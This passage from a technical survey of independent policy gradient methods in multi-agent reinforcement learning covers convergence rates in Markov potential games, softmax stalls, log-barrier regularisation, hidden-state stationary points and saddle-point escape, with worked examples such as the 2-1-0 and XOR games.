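for every agent $i$ and every change that it makes alone. As Leonardos and colleagues point out, each agent's return is then the potential plus a term that depends only on the other agents' policies. That extra term drops out when agent $i$ differentiates with respect to its own policy, so $\nabla_{\pi_i}J_i=\nabla_{\pi_i}\Phi$. The projection also splits by agent, since each agent's probabilities have to sum to 1 on their own. Simultaneous independent updates therefore coincide exactly with one projected gradient step on $\Phi$. When the agents share a reward, $\Phi$ is simply the team's return.

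The rest of the proof turns steady ascent into a small Nash gap. In the version in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, rewards lie between 0 and 1, $S$ is the number of states and $A_i$ is the number of agent $i$'s actions. The gradient of $\Phi$ cannot change too abruptly: between two joint policies it changes by at most $\beta=2\sum_iA_i/(1-\gamma)^3$ times the distance between them. If the step size is $\eta=1/\beta$, an update cannot overshoot so far that the potential falls. With $G_t=(\pi^{t+1}-\pi^t)/\eta$, the distance moved divided by the step size, each update satisfies

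$$\Phi(\pi^{t+1})-\Phi(\pi^t)\ge\frac{\eta}{2}\|G_t\|^2.$$

The potential is bounded, so these gains have a finite sum and $\|G_t\|$ must go to zero. The inequality for a single agent with fixed partners then gives

$$\text{Nash gap}(\pi^{t+1})\le4M\sqrt{S}\,\|G_t\|,$$

where $M$ is the largest factor by which two joint policies can differ in how often they visit the same state. Putting the two inequalities together bounds the average squared Nash gap over $T$ updates:

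$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{Nash gap}(\pi^t)^2\le\frac{64\,M^2S\,(\Phi_{\max}-\Phi_{\min})\sum_iA_i}{(1-\gamma)^3\,T}.$$

The number of updates must grow as $1/\epsilon^2$ to bring the root-mean-square gap down to $\epsilon$. Leonardos and colleagues prove the same rate by the same method.

The theorem is a better guide to where learning can end than to how long it takes, because its constants are very pessimistic. In the two-network game, with the rewards halved to fit the theorem's range, the prescribed step size is 0.000016 and $M$ is about 36. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.1, when the best return is about 16, takes about 13 trillion updates. In one run plotted in the paper, the learners start near the mixed equilibrium and move away from it within 60 updates, evidently with much larger steps.

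### What faster rates buy

*Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) improves the convergence rate by removing its explicit dependence on the number of states. The update adds $\eta\bar Q_i(s,\cdot)$ to the policy before projecting, without the factor $d_\pi(s)$ that slows learning in rarely visited states. In Boutilier's game, this would let agent 1 learn to match in the risky state even while it always takes the safe branch, as long as it can evaluate its actions there. Progress is still measured relative to equilibrium, using Nash regret, which is the largest gain any agent could get by changing only its own policy, averaged over all updates.

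Natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy, has a simple form under softmax. In a one-state game every agent multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(\eta\bar r_i(a_i))$, where $\bar r_i$ is the action's average reward against the others' current policies, and then normalises. Ding and colleagues credit Fox and colleagues with showing in 2022 that this method converges in Markov potential games, but only in the limit. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, add a rate. For $n$ agents in a one-state game with step size $1/(2\sqrt n)$, they prove that the average Nash gap over $K$ updates is at most

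$$\frac{2\phi_{\max}}{K}\left(1+\frac{2\sqrt n}{c\,\delta}\right).$$

Here $\phi_{\max}$ bounds the potential, $c$ is the smallest probability that any agent gives to its currently best action during learning, and $\delta$ is that action's smallest lead over the next best. The gap now shrinks as $1/K$, but the bound becomes useless if the learners pass close to a point where some agent is nearly indifferent.

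As an example, take the 2-1-0 game with its rewards again halved and both agents starting at the same probability of playing $a$. From uniform play, $c=0.5$ and $\delta=0.25$, so the bound is about $47/K$. From a probability of 0.34, just above the mixed equilibrium at 1/3, $\delta$ is only 0.01 and the bound rises to about $1{,}670/K$. The bound from 0.33 is similar, about $1{,}690/K$, but agents starting there end at $(b,b)$ and earn half the reward of those starting at 0.34, who end at $(a,a)$.

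The next table compares how the bounds grow in games with states. The entries for Ding and colleagues follow Sun and colleagues' comparison. The table omits constant factors, and the papers define $M$ slightly differently.

| Work | Update | Updates needed for a Nash gap of $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| *Gradient play in stochastic games* | projected gradient | $M^2S\sum_iA_i\,/\,(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2$ |
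| Ding and colleagues, any potential game | projected action values | $M^4n\max_iA_i\,/\,(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2$ |
| Ding and colleagues, shared reward | projected action values | $Mn\max_iA_i\,/\,(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2$ |
| Sun and colleagues | natural gradient, softmax | $M\sqrt n\,/\,(1-\gamma)^2c\,\delta\,\epsilon$, after an initial period |

None of these bounds grows with the number of joint actions, which is the attraction of learning independently. Ten agents with five actions each have 50 actions between them but 9,765,625 joint actions. The bound for a central learner using projected gradient ascent is proportional to the number of joint actions, while the bound for independent learners grows with the 50 individual actions. But the central learner provably approaches the optimum, while independent learners are guaranteed to approach only an equilibrium. A faster rate only gets them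 sooner to whichever equilibrium their starting point leads to.

The same trade-off holds when agents must estimate their gradients from play. In *Gradient play in stochastic games*, each agent sees the state, its own action and its own reward. All agents hold their policies fixed while they collect experience, then all take one gradient step. The number of samples needed grows as $n/\epsilon^6$. Leonardos and colleagues obtain the same power of $\epsilon$ for agents that estimate their gradients directly from sampled episodes. Ding and colleagues obtain $1/\epsilon^5$ for a method that also handles very large state spaces by approximating action values with linear functions.

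Agents that learn from samples must also keep trying every action, which keeps the Nash gap from reaching exactly zero. *Gradient play in stochastic games* tested its sampling method on a three-by-three grid where two agents each receive a reward of 1 only when both are in the upper-left corner or both are in the lower-right. With 10% of each policy reserved for random moves, 300 updates of 10,000 steps each brought the Nash gap close to zero, and the agents spent most of their time together in the rewarded corners. Since both corners give the same reward, the experiment does not test whether the agents would find the better corner if the rewards differed.

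### How close to an equilibrium is close enough

The theorem that strict equilibria are exactly the strict local maxima of the potential applies to games with any number of states, so the 13 equilibria of the two-network game are 13 separate peaks. A peak's steepness depends on $\Delta$, the smallest loss rate across all agents and states at the equilibrium $\pi^\star$. An agent's loss rate in state $s$ is the amount by which its chosen action beats the next best, multiplied by $d_{\pi^\star}(s)/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a small distance away from the equilibrium lowers the potential by at least $\Delta/2$ times that distance, apart from terms that shrink faster than the distance.

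*Gradient play in stochastic games* also proves how near the learners must be for capture to be certain. Measure the distance between two policies by adding up the absolute differences in an agent's action probabilities in one state, and take the largest such sum over all agents and states. Learners who start within

$$\frac{\Delta\,(1-\gamma)^3}{8\,n\,S\sum_iA_i}$$

of a strict equilibrium get closer by at least $\eta\Delta/2$ with every update until they reach it exactly, after finitely many updates. This holds in any stochastic game in which every policy visits every state, with or without a potential, and for any step size. Larger steps only make the capture faster.

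The radius is far smaller than the real basins. In the 2-1-0 game, it guarantees that learners end at $(b,b)$ if each plays $a$ at most 0.4% of the time, but 33% is low enough. For the best equilibrium of the two-network game, it covers only policies that put less than one ten-millionth of their probability on network 2 in each state. The paper infers from the formula that equilibria with a larger $\Delta$ have larger basins. The bound does grow with $\Delta$, but it is too loose to show which basins are larger. In the paper's repeated prisoner's dilemma, more starting points led to cooperation when $\Delta$ was larger, which is some evidence for the inference.

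### A trap that comes from the transitions

In the games so far, the reward itself depends on whether the agents match. Zhang and colleagues construct a trap in which each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action. Each agent is at location A, B or C and sees only its own location:

- At A, action $b$ earns 1 and keeps the agent at A with probability 0.99. Action $a$ earns nothing and takes it to B with probability 0.99. Otherwise each action has the other's effect on location.
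- At B, the agent earns nothing. If the other agent is also at B, it moves on to C with probability 0.9 and returns to A otherwise. If it is alone, it stays with probability 0.9 and returns to A otherwise.
- At C, the agent earns 10, then returns to A with probability 0.9 and stays otherwise.

The team maximises the two agents' combined average reward per step. If both play $a$ at A, they repeatedly meet at B and go on to C, earning 6.18 per step. If both play $b$, they earn 1.87. Softmax learners nevertheless always converge to the inferior policy if they start close enough to it. When both agents always play $b$, the derivative of the team's reward with respect to either agent's probability of playing $a$ is about −4.69, so an agent that shifts 1% of its probability to $a$ reduces the team's reward by nearly 0.05 per step. The derivatives stay negative in a small square around that policy,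 and Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that both agents' probabilities of playing $a$ fall to zero from any start inside the square.

Their explanation, which applies to any strict equilibrium, is that the loss is proportional to a small shift in probability, while the gain is proportional only to its square. That is nearly right, but $b$ also takes an agent to B by accident 1% of the time, and an agent alone at B usually stays there for a while. So a partner who never plays $a$ is still at B on about 8% of steps. As a worked illustration, the derivative can be split by the partner's location. When the partner is at A, as it is most of the time, playing $a$ lowers the team's total later reward by about 7.3. When the partner is already at B, playing $a$ raises it by about 18.6. Weighting these effects by how often the agent is at A in each situation gives −6.1 and +1.4, for a total of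 −4.7.

An agent cannot act on the difference because it does not see where its partner is. If it saw this, it would learn to play $a$ whenever its partner was at B. Once both agents did that, going to B first would also increase an agent's return. When both are at A, playing $a$ alone would gain about 11.6 instead of losing 7.3. Gradient learners that saw both locations would therefore leave this trap through unilateral changes, each of which increases the return of the agent making it. The example needs hidden information as well as independent policies, whereas learners stall in the 2-1-0 game even when they see everything.

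### Which games have a potential

When agents have different rewards, the potential condition is hard to meet, and a game can fail it even if it has a potential in every state. In a potential game with one state, each agent's reward is the potential plus an extra term that depends only on the others' actions, so the agent can't influence that term. With several states, the agent's action also affects which state comes next, and therefore which extra terms it will receive. Those terms can then enter its gradient, and there may be no single function that all the agents climb.

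If agents in a Markov potential game change their policies one at a time and eventually return to where they began, the gains of the agents who moved must add up to zero. A game that fails this test is not a Markov potential game. *Gradient play in stochastic games* gives a cycle of four changes in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which every mover gains, so the repeated game fails the test even though the one-shot game has a potential. Leonardos and colleagues give further examples of games outside the class, including some in which all agents would like to coordinate. They also show that some states in a Markov potential game can be purely competitive when taken alone.

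A stochastic game as a whole has a potential if every state has one and actions do not influence transitions, but the game then reduces to separate one-shot games. Wireless transmission is a less trivial case. Each user chooses its transmission power, sees only its own battery level, and wants both a high data rate and a full battery. Users interfere with one another, but each user's reward equals a common function of everyone's transmission power and battery level, minus a term that depends only on the other users. Since each user's battery drains only through its own transmissions, the game as a whole has a potential.

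*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games* (2026) relaxes the condition by allowing an agent's gain from changing its policy to differ from the change in the potential by up to $\alpha$. It also measures success by Nash regret, which depends on how much each agent could gain by changing its policy alone.

### How far below the optimum

When agents share a reward, the optimum is always one of the points where learning can stop, but the convergence theorems do not limit how much worse the other points can be. In the two-network game, the worst strict equilibrium yields 52% of the best return. Agents caught in the trap at location A earn 30% of what they would get by meeting.

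When agents have different rewards, even reaching the maximum of the potential may not be optimal for the group. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* illustrates this with Pigou's network, a standard traffic example. One unit of traffic can take a road that always costs 1 or a road whose cost equals the fraction $x$ of traffic on it. The second road has the lower cost as long as anyone uses the first, so everyone ends up on it at a cost of 1. Splitting the traffic equally would cut the average cost to 0.75. The ratio of these costs, 4/3, is called the price of anarchy. The drivers in effect minimise the potential $x^2/2+(1-x)$, which is lowest at $x=1$, while the average cost is $x^2+(1-x)$, which is lowest at $x=1/2$. A better learning algorithm for the drivers' own objectives would therefore not close the gap. In the two-network game, by contrast, the learners optimise the right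 function but stop at a suboptimal local maximum.

For a shared reward, the proof yields one simple guarantee of quality. With small enough steps and exact gradients, the team's return never falls, so the final return is at least the starting one. In the 2-1-0 game, every other equilibrium has a return of 1 or less, so two agents whose expected return starts above 1 must end at $(a,a)$. About 18% of uniformly drawn starting points meet this condition, though direct learners actually reach $(a,a)$ from 78%. Uniform play does not meet it, because the agents' expected return starts at 0.75.

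## Where the gradient vanishes away from any equilibrium

In a Markov potential game, a small gradient step guarantees a small Nash gap only under the direct parameterisation and if agents can respond to the full state. If either condition fails, learners can stall at a joint policy where some agent could do better by changing only its own policy. Under softmax the stall is temporary, though sometimes extremely long, but it can be permanent when agents cannot see the full state.

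### How softmax slows a rare action

The softmax gradient multiplies each action's averaged advantage by the probability of that action. In the 2-1-0 game, suppose agent 1 plays $a$ with probability 0.99 and agent 2 plays it with probability 0.01. They almost always mismatch and earn about 0.03 on average. Agent 2 could raise this to 1.98 by switching to $a$, so the Nash gap is about 1.95.

With a step size of 0.01, direct learners raise agent 2's probability of $a$ to one half in 28 updates, while softmax learners need about 2,800. The factor of 0.01 shrinks agent 2's gradient, and a probability near zero also changes little when its logit changes. Starting ten times closer to the corner requires roughly ten times as many updates.

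The softmax gradient is zero in the limit where the joint policy becomes deterministic. Zhang and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper on softmax gradient play that this holds at every deterministic joint policy, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

### A game whose only equilibrium is the optimum

The 2022 paper includes a small shared-reward game in which learners stall even when they start from uniform play:

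| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | −1 | 0.14 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Agent 1 plays 3 | 0.2 | −1 |

Agent 1's action 1 is always worse than its action 2. If agent 1 never plays action 1, agent 2 does better with its own action 1, and agent 1's best reply to that is action 3. The pair (3, 1), worth 0.2, is therefore both the optimum and the only equilibrium, so learners cannot get stuck at an inferior one.

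Action 3 earns −0.4 on average against a partner who plays at random, while action 2 earns 0.155, so agent 1 quickly settles on action 2. Agent 2 then gains only 0.01 by playing action 1 instead of action 2, so it shifts slowly toward action 1. Action 3 becomes agent 1's best choice only once agent 2 plays action 1 more than 96.6% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues ran natural policy gradient on this game with a step size of 5. The following figures come from working its multiplicative update through by hand from uniform play:

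| Update | Probability that agent 2 plays 1 | Average reward of action 3 | Probability that agent 1 plays 3 | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.60 | −0.29 | 0.000004 | 0.004 |
| 65 | 0.967 | 0.161 | $2\times10^{-26}$ | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.994 | 0.193 | $7\times10^{-25}$ | 0.033 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.200 | $2\times10^{-16}$ | 0.040 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.200 | $8\times10^{-8}$ | 0.040 |
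| 400 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.98 | 0.001 |

Action 2's value stays between 0.155 and 0.160. Action 3's value overtakes it at about update 65, but by then agent 1 almost never plays action 3. Action 3's advantage is at most 0.04, so each update multiplies its probability by at most $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22, and the probability takes more than 300 updates to recover. This matches Zhang and colleagues' plots. In their appendix, action 3 overtakes action 2 near iteration 70, and in the main plots the run is stuck from about iteration 100 to 400, with a gradient close to zero and a clearly positive Nash gap.

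The Nash gap almost disappears around update 65, then rises again because agent 2's continued learning gives agent 1 a reason to change its policy. Stopping training as soon as the gap was small would yield a policy with a value of 0.16 instead of 0.2.

Direct learners with the same step size reach the optimum in 29 updates. Their probability of playing action 3 also falls at first, to exactly zero after one update, but the projected update can raise a probability from zero as soon as the action becomes the better one.

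Ordinary softmax gradient suppresses rare actions less severely than natural gradient does, because the probability factor also slows their decline. But it recovers much more slowly from any given probability. Suppose agent 2 always plays action 1, and agent 1 plays action 3 with a small probability $x$ and action 2 otherwise. At a step size of 5, raising the probability of action 3 to one half takes about $5\ln(1/x)$ updates with natural gradient and about $2.5/x$ with ordinary gradient. For $x=0.001$, that is about 35 and 2,500 updates respectively. Zhang and colleagues extended one plot of the ordinary gradient run to 20,000 iterations and report that the run gets stuck similarly.

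### The coefficient $c$

For softmax, the inequality that links the gradient to the Nash gap acquires an extra divisor. Let $c(\theta)$ be the probability that an agent gives to its currently best action, or actions if several tie, in the state where this probability is lowest. Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Nash gap}_i(\theta)\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{A_i}\,M(\theta)}{c(\theta)}\,\big\|\nabla_{\theta_i}J_i(\theta)\big\|,$$

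where $A_i$ is the agent's number of actions and $M(\theta)$ is the largest value of $1/d_\theta(s)$ over all states. They call the inequality non-uniform because no single constant can replace the fraction for all policies.

The divisor comes from the softmax gradient formula, since recovering an action's advantage from its gradient entry requires dividing by the action's probability. During the stall in the three-by-two game, agent 1's gradient has length about $0.057x$, where $x$ is the probability of action 3. The inequality multiplies this length by $\sqrt3/x$, which gives a bound of 0.098 for any small $x$. The true gap is 0.04, so the inequality is reasonably tight here even when the gradient is very small.

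At an exact stationary point, $c$ can only be 0 or 1. In a one-state game, this is because any action that an agent plays with positive probability must have zero advantage there. If the best action is one of these, no action has a positive advantage, and the agent cannot gain by changing its policy. A stationary point that is not an equilibrium therefore gives the best action a probability of exactly zero, which softmax can reach only with infinite logits.

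Zhang and colleagues prove that softmax learners with small enough steps converge to an equilibrium in any Markov potential game where every policy visits every state and the stationary policies are isolated. The three-by-two game meets both conditions, so the stall there is a delay. Boutilier's game meets neither, because policies can avoid its risky state and its equilibria form a plateau.

The theorem does not bound the convergence time, and it allows only small step sizes. For natural gradient in the three-by-two game, the largest allowed step size is about 0.21, which would lengthen the run from 400 updates to more than 9,000. Existing bounds on the time depend on the smallest $c$ along the whole path. The bound on the number of updates needed to reach a Nash gap of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/(c\,\epsilon^2)$ for natural gradient and as $1/(c^2\epsilon^2)$ for ordinary gradient. With $c=2\times10^{-26}$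 and $\epsilon=0.01$, the natural-gradient bound is around $10^{30}$ updates even without its constant factor. The actual delay is much shorter because natural gradient recovers in time proportional to $\ln(1/c)$ in this game.

That recovery relies on exact gradients. An agent that learns only from the actions it plays would have to try action 3 to discover that it had become the better choice. At a probability of $10^{-26}$, the agent would never try it in practice, so it would stall permanently.

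### How small $c$ can become

A single softmax learner can already face delays beyond any practical limit. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a Markov decision process with at most three actions per state. The agent has exact gradients, starts from uniform play, and begins its episodes in uniformly random states, so poor exploration is not the cause. Bringing its average shortfall down to 0.07 still takes at least

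$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. Since a team in which only one agent's actions matter is a special case of a shared-reward game, the bound also applies to teams.

The construction is a chain of states. In each main state, one action ends the episode with a reward of about 0.5. The best action gives no immediate reward, but leads through earlier states of the chain to a reward close to 1. Until the agent has learned what to do in those earlier states, this route is worth less than 0.5, so the probability of the best action keeps falling. The longer the agent takes to learn the earlier states, the further this probability falls and the longer it takes to recover.

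Li and colleagues show that each state's learning time is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the learning time for the state two places earlier. If the first state took 1,000 updates, the third would take at least about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion. Zhang and colleagues summarise this result as showing that $c$ can be exponentially small in the number of states. For a fixed discount factor, the lower bound on learning time is a power of the number of states, with an exponent that grows exponentially with the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$.

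### Why natural gradient protects one learner but not several

Natural gradient removes the probability factor. For a single agent, this is enough to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum in a number of updates proportional to $1/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$, regardless of the number of states.

The single-agent guarantee depends on comparing the current policy with an optimal one. The advantages of the optimal policy's actions, averaged over the states that policy visits, are proportional to the optimality gap, so they are positive on average until the agent is optimal. Natural gradient adds these advantages to the actions' log-probabilities. It therefore raises the probabilities of the optimal actions on balance, apart from a normalising term whose total stays bounded.

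With several learners, the advantages of the individual actions in the best joint action can sum to zero or less. At uniform play in the three-by-two game, the average reward is −0.225, and a central controller would give the best pair, (3, 1), an advantage of 0.425. But action 3 has an advantage of −0.175 for agent 1 alone, and action 1 has an advantage of only 0.012 for agent 2. These sum to about −0.16, so the first update makes the best pair less likely.

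Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the ranking of the actions' averaged values can change. In a one-state problem with a single agent, each action has a fixed reward, so the best action never changes. With several agents, an action's averaged value depends on what the others currently do, so an action can become the best one after an agent has almost stopped playing it. Their runs with three and eight agents show the same pattern.

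### Keeping every action alive with a log barrier

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues analyse is to add a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero:

$$\tilde J_i(\theta)=J_i(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{s,a_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s).$$

This log barrier adds $\lambda-\lambda A_i\,\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$ to each entry of the gradient. For a rare action, this term is close to $\lambda$ because its first part is not multiplied by the action's probability. Each agent can compute the term from its own policy, so learning remains independent. An entropy bonus also favours random policies, but it pushes less strongly when an action's probability is near zero, and the paper does not prove an equally strong guarantee for it.

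With $\lambda=0.003$, the value used in the experiments, the probability of action 3 would settle at about 0.5% if agent 2 kept playing at random, instead of falling towards $10^{-26}$. As agent 2 shifts to action 1, the disadvantage of action 3 shrinks and its probability rises. In the plots, learners with the barrier converge faster than those without it. According to the appendix, all the methods do well when they start close to a stable equilibrium, and the barrier helps most when learners start near a stationary point that is not an equilibrium.

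The barrier removes $c$ from the bounds, which omit constant factors. In these bounds, $n$ is the number of agents, $A$ is the largest number of actions any agent has, $R$ is the range of the potential per step, and $M$ is now the largest value of $M(\theta)$ over all policies.

| Softmax method | Updates needed for a Nash gap of $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $nARM^2/((1-\gamma)^4c^2\epsilon^2)$ |
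| Natural gradient | $nR^2M/((1-\gamma)^3c\,\epsilon^2)$ |
| Gradient with barrier | $nA^2RM^2/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ |
| Natural gradient with barrier | $nARM^2/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ |

The barrier introduces bias because it keeps every action in use, including the bad ones, so learners settle near an equilibrium but not at it. At the stationary point computed for the three-by-two game with $\lambda=0.003$, agent 1 plays action 3 about 92% of the time and action 2 about 7%. The average reward is 0.191 instead of 0.2, and the Nash gap is 0.006. To guarantee a gap of $\epsilon$, the theorem for ordinary gradient sets $\lambda=\epsilon/(MA)$, so reducing the bias requires a weaker barrier and more updates. With natural gradient, the barrier can also make updates numerically unstable, because it adds a term proportional to $1/\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$ to the exponent. The experiments capped each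 change at 1.

A weak barrier brings learners close to an equilibrium but does not determine which one. In the 2-1-0 game with $\lambda=0.003$, for example, a stationary point remains near $(b,b)$, with each agent playing $a$ about 0.3% of the time.

### Hidden states: opposite effects that cancel

Softmax stalls occur because an agent has almost stopped playing its best action. But in the game with states L, middle and R from Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper on networked agents, the gradient is zero even though the agent plays each of its two actions half the time.

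Let $p$ be the probability that the agent chooses left. In the long run, moves from L to the middle must be as frequent as moves back, so $d(L)(1-p)=d(M)\,p$, where $d$ is the share of time spent in a state and $M$ is the middle. In the same way, $d(R)\,p=d(M)(1-p)$. Since the reward is 1 everywhere except in the middle, the average reward is

$$J(p)=1-d(M)=1-\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p(1-p)}.$$

This gives $2/3$ at $p=\tfrac12$ and $10/13$ at $p=\tfrac14$. The derivative is

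$$J'(p)=-\frac{1-2p}{(1-p+p^2)^2},$$

which is zero at $p=\tfrac12$ and points away from it on both sides.

At $p=\tfrac12$ the agent spends a third of its time in each state. Choosing left has an advantage of $+\tfrac13$ in L, where it keeps the agent at a reward, and $-\tfrac13$ in R, where it takes the agent away from one. In the middle the advantage is 0, since both directions lead to a reward. An agent that could see the state would have a separate gradient for each state and would learn to go left in L and right in R. This agent cannot see the state, so it has a single gradient, in which the three advantages average to zero.

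More accurate value estimates would not help. The 2026 paper stresses that even if the agent knew the exact value of every action in every state, its gradient would still average over the states that its policy cannot distinguish.

The agent can do better even without seeing the state. The paper compares $p=\tfrac12$ with $p=\tfrac14$ and concludes that the Nash gap is at least $4/39$, or about 0.10. The full gap is $1/3$, because an agent that always goes right reaches R and earns 1 on every step from then on. The paper also gives a version that fits its network model, in which agent 1 first records its choice in its own state and agent 2's state then responds to that record. At $p=\tfrac12$ and $p=\tfrac14$, this version gives the same rewards as the original.

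A small disturbance ends this stall. With a softmax step size of 0.1, a deviation of 0.001 from $p=\tfrac12$ grows to 0.1 in roughly 100 updates. But softmax learners commonly start with all logits at zero, which gives exactly $p=\tfrac12$, and with exact gradients they would stay there forever.

### Local optima that are not equilibria

A disturbance does not always help learners escape a stationary point, because the point may be a local optimum. Peshkin and colleagues argued that some local optima of independent gradient learning are not Nash equilibria. In their proof, the return depends on one parameter per agent. With agent 2's parameter fixed at its best value $c$, the return has two peaks in agent 1's parameter, a lower one at $a$ and a higher one at $b$. The point $(a,c)$ is a local optimum, but agent 1 could gain by jumping alone from $a$ to $b$.

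The proof specifies the shape of the return but does not give a game that produces that shape. Under the direct parameterisation, a fully observed game in which every policy visits every state cannot produce it, because when the other agents' policies are fixed, every local optimum of an agent's return is also a global optimum. The theorem therefore requires some restriction on the policies.

In an example from DeWeese and Qu, a single agent moves between a left and a right state, with the same probability $\theta$ of going right in both. (Adding a second agent whose actions have no effect would make it a two-agent game.) With a discount factor of 0.8 and 60% of episodes starting on the left, the total cost is 5.4 for always going left and 1.2 for always going right. But the cost rises at a rate of 7.8 as $\theta$ increases from zero, and it keeps rising until $\theta$ is about 0.32, so gradient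 learners that start below this value end up always going left. Any small change from that policy raises the cost, even though the agent could lower its cost by 4.2 by switching alone to always going right.

### Testing a policy for several steps

DeWeese and Qu's remedy is to draw a complete deterministic policy and follow it for $k$ steps before drawing again. With $k=1$, the gradient compares staying on the left with going right once and then coming back. Starting on the left, staying costs 5 in total and the detour costs 6.8. With $k=3$, the agent spends two free steps on the right before it returns, so the detour costs only 5.07, and the savings in episodes that start on the right now outweigh the difference. At $\theta=0$, the slope of the cost falls from 7.8 at $k=1$ to 1.1 at $k=2$ and −1.1 at $k=3$, so the local optimum disappears at $k=3$, as the paper's plots also show.

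The general theorem covers every stationary point and boundary local optimum of the $k$-step objective. If the designer draws one deterministic policy there and keeps it, its expected cost exceeds that of the best deterministic policy in the class by at most

$$\frac{8\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,g_{\max},$$

where $g_{\max}$ bounds the size of the cost per step. With exact gradients, projected gradient descent comes within a term of order $1/T$ of this bound after $T$ updates. The bound is cautious. In the two-state example it rules out a shortfall of 4.2 only from $k=14$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and costs of at most 1, it falls below 1 only when $k$ is about 665.

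The paper also tests the idea on two games with two agents. In the first, each agent holds the number 0 or 1, sees only its own number and chooses its next one. The team earns 3 when both choose 0 and 10 when both choose 1, and it loses 5 for each agent that switches. With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing 0 returns 24.2 and always choosing 1 returns 95.8. When both hold 0, switching to 1 together for one step and then going back loses 12 compared with staying at 0. Switching for two steps loses 4.8, but switching for three gains 1.7, so the stall at 0 ends at $k=3$.

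In the second game, the agents stand on opposite sides of a wall and see each other only when both are next to it. Staying there together earns 5 per step, staying together at the far ends earns 18, and leaving either place carries a penalty of 30. Always meeting at the wall returns 41.7, while the best policy returns 152.2. DeWeese and Qu report an escape at $k=7$, the first value at which their calculation shows a benefit from moving towards the best policy. Looking slightly further ahead at first makes that move appear worse, raising its average loss from 30.9 at $k=1$ to 46.3 at $k=2$.

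Learners could leave earlier through a different policy, in which the agents stay at the wall when both are there but head for the far ends from everywhere else. Applying the paper's advantages and weights to this policy gives a small average gain at $k=3$. Once the agents have learned to stay at the far ends, leaving the wall also increases their return.

In the game with L, middle and R, $p=\tfrac12$ remains stationary for every $k$ because left and right are symmetric. But the method ends by drawing one deterministic policy and keeping it. Always choosing left and always choosing right both earn 1 in the long run, so drawing either policy solves the problem without any learning.

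The remedy works largely because it draws the agents' policies jointly, which independent learners cannot do. If each agent in the 2-1-0 game instead drew its own action and held it for $k$ steps, the agents would match as often as before, but in longer runs. A joint draw also requires a separate weight for every combination of deterministic policies. There are 16 combinations in the number-matching game and 576 in the wall game.

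## Near a mixed equilibrium: how noise and step size free learners from saddle points

In the 2-1-0 game, both agents earn 2/3 at the mixed equilibrium, where each plays $a$ a third of the time. Exact learners placed there never move, but almost any disturbance frees them. Let $u=p-\tfrac13$ and $v=q-\tfrac13$ be the agents' deviations. The expected reward is then

$$J=\tfrac23+3uv=\tfrac23+\tfrac34\big[(u+v)^2-(u-v)^2\big].$$

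If only one agent deviates, the reward stays the same. It rises if both deviate in the same direction and falls if they deviate in opposite directions. Each exact update multiplies $u+v$ by $1+3\eta$ and $u-v$ by $1-3\eta$, so for small steps the learners approach the saddle along $u-v$ and move away from it along $u+v$.

The agents' distance from the equilibrium grows geometrically, so the number of updates they need to leave it depends only on the logarithm of their starting distance. The table gives the number of updates until both agents are 0.1 away from 1/3, if they start with equal deviations.

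| Initial deviation | Updates at $\eta=0.01$ | Updates at $\eta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 156 | 18 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 390 | 44 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 857 | 97 |

Softmax learners have the same saddle, but their growth factor is only about $1+0.3\eta$, so they need roughly ten times as many updates.

A saddle can also delay learners that start far from it. Suppose $p=0.667$, $q=0$ and $\eta=0.01$. The sum $p+q$ is barely above 2/3, so the agents first move towards the saddle. Their expected reward stays between 0.60 and 0.75 from update 27 to update 233, so for most of the run the reward curve looks like that of learners that have converged. They reach the optimum at about update 281.

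### When the agents must choose different actions

Now let two agents earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the XOR game. Its expected reward is

$$J(p,q)=p+q-2pq,$$

with derivatives $1-2q$ and $1-2p$. The mixed equilibrium is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, worth 1/2, and the two optima are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Here the difference $p-q$ grows, by a factor of $1+2\eta$ per update, while the agents' shared deviation from 1/2 shrinks.

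If identical learners start with the same policy, exact gradients keep their policies equal. From $p=q=0.9$ with $\eta=0.01$, they come within 0.001 of $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ after 297 updates. This looks like successful learning because their reward rises from 0.18 to 0.5 as they approach the saddle, which is the highest point along the diagonal $p=q$.

A tiny difference between $p$ and $q$ is enough to separate them. If $p-q$ starts at one millionth and both probabilities start close to 1/2, the agents reach an optimum after about 700 updates, but the reward stays below 0.505 for the first 580.

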